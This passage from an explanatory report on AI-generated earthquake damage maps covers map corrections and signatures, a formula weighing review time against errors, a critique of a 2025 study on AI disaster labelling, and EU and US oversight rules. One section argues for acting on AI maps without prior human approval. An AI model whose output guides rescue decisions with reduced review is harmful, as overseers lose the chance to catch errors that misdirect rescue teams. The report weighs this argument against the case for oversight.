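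The other 62% depend on corrections, which often miss some users, as the outdated epicentre in the US Geological Survey's own fatality model showed. An agency can reach more users by sharing a live layer instead of a file and keeping a list of everyone who received a copy. Printing an expiry time on the map helps even with copies that nobody can trace, because a driver using one can see that it is out of date.

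A signature on a map at least gives people someone to ask about it. The signer's name alone is weak evidence that the map can be trusted, but it's reasonable to trust the map more if the signature also records what the signer checked.

### The case for acting without approval

Approval takes time, and after an earthquake the delay may cost lives. A simple rule compares the two. If p is the chance that a map would send a team to the wrong place, d the share of such errors that a review catches, and H the time the team would lose, the review saves time on average if it takes less than

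p × d × H.

Suppose 10% of maps would send a team to the wrong district for three hours, and a review catches half of these errors. The review then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 180 = 9 minutes per map. A five-minute check is worthwhile, but a 20-minute check would take more time than it saves. If 40% of maps had such errors, a review of up to 36 minutes would be worthwhile.

The rule assumes that the team has to wait for approval, but the team can often set out with the unapproved map while an analyst checks it and redirects them by radio if necessary. A demolition crew, however, should always wait for approval.

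Supporters of faster automation can also point out that people make serious mistakes without AI, as the volunteers did when they tagged damage after Typhoon Haiyan. The fair comparison for an imperfect map is whatever the office would use if the signer rejected it, which may be scattered phone calls that give an even worse picture.

Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, appear to offer stronger evidence for automation. They report that their AI was 38.93% more accurate than people with experience of disasters. The AI chose the right answer 88% of the time and the people 63.34%, so the difference was about 25 percentage points:

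(88 − 63.34) ÷ 63.34 ≈ 0.389.

The 61 participants included 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and only 12 people with a professional or similar stake in rescue or relief. They used a web application to label tweets, photographs, and satellite and drone images, for example as showing "no damage" or "major damage". They did not judge maps, choose routes or order evacuations. Each item came from a random record, so participants weren't following one disaster as it developed.

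Most of the AI's 25-point lead came from the models that classified the images and text. A simple program that always accepted those models' top answer scored 82%. The structured decision-making method raised this to 88%, so it accounts for about six points of the lead.

The labels also favoured the AI. The researchers counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images, so a participant who called a lightly damaged house undamaged would have been wrong with a satellite image and right with a drone image. The AI had learned these conventions from thousands of examples, while the participants had a short tutorial.

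Some of the published results also contradict each other. Dcruz and colleagues report that 1,736 of 1,809 test scenarios (96%) received the perfect score of 5, but that the average score was 1.4. Even if all the others had received the minimum of −5, the average would have been about 4.6.

The study suggests that a trained classifier can sort large numbers of images better than people with little practice. It doesn't test whether an AI should act without approval, because no group of people reviewed the AI's answers. Dcruz and colleagues themselves call for safety mechanisms before irreversible decisions.

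### Laws and guidance

Most of the rules that could apply by December 2026 depend on what people use a map for.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover the damage map? | Does it cover the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Oversight rules for emergency dispatch systems apply from 2 December 2027 | Probably not a general damage map | It covers AI systems intended for certain decisions, such as dispatch |
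| US memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025 for federal agencies | Only if the map is a main basis for a high-impact decision | Yes, when AI output is a main basis for it |
| Emergency Mapping Guidelines | Voluntary | Yes | No |
| Humanitarian data guidance | Voluntary | Yes, as data that an organisation manages | Only indirectly |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties match several of the conditions for a useful signature, but they don't ensure that a correction reaches everyone who copied a map.

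The EU has postponed these rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law moved the start date for the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

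The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to the Annex III entry on systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch first responders or set dispatch priorities. Since a system's intended purpose determines its category, an agent sold to rank streets for rescue crews would probably count as high-risk, while one that only shows where buildings have collapsed probably would not. The difference could be small in practice, because a commander can turn a damage map into a ranking within minutes. Another Annex III entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential public assistance, and might include an agent that decides which households get emergency housing.

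The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the draft guidelines for the EU AI Act, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, although the rules for high-risk systems require it. A high-risk agent therefore stays high-risk even if a person approves its maps. The act generally wouldn't apply to an American organisation that used an American agent to map damage in Venezuela for people working there.

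Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office sets requirements for US federal agencies' use of AI. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. These requirements would probably apply if FEMA refused aid mainly because of an AI damage label. They might not apply if an inspector used the same label only to decide which house to visit first. The memorandum doesn't bind counties, so it wouldn't cover an evacuation order from Los Angeles County.

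The Emergency Mapping Guidelines, from an international working group of satellite-mapping organisations, cover how to produce and present emergency maps, including their image sources and dates. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates UN and other aid organisations, has guidance on managing humanitarian data that includes principles on quality and transparency. Neither document was written to cover AI agents, and neither is legally binding. An aid agency that wants a complete provenance record or the right to block an agent's map will therefore have to write those requirements into its own procedures and its contract with the supplier.
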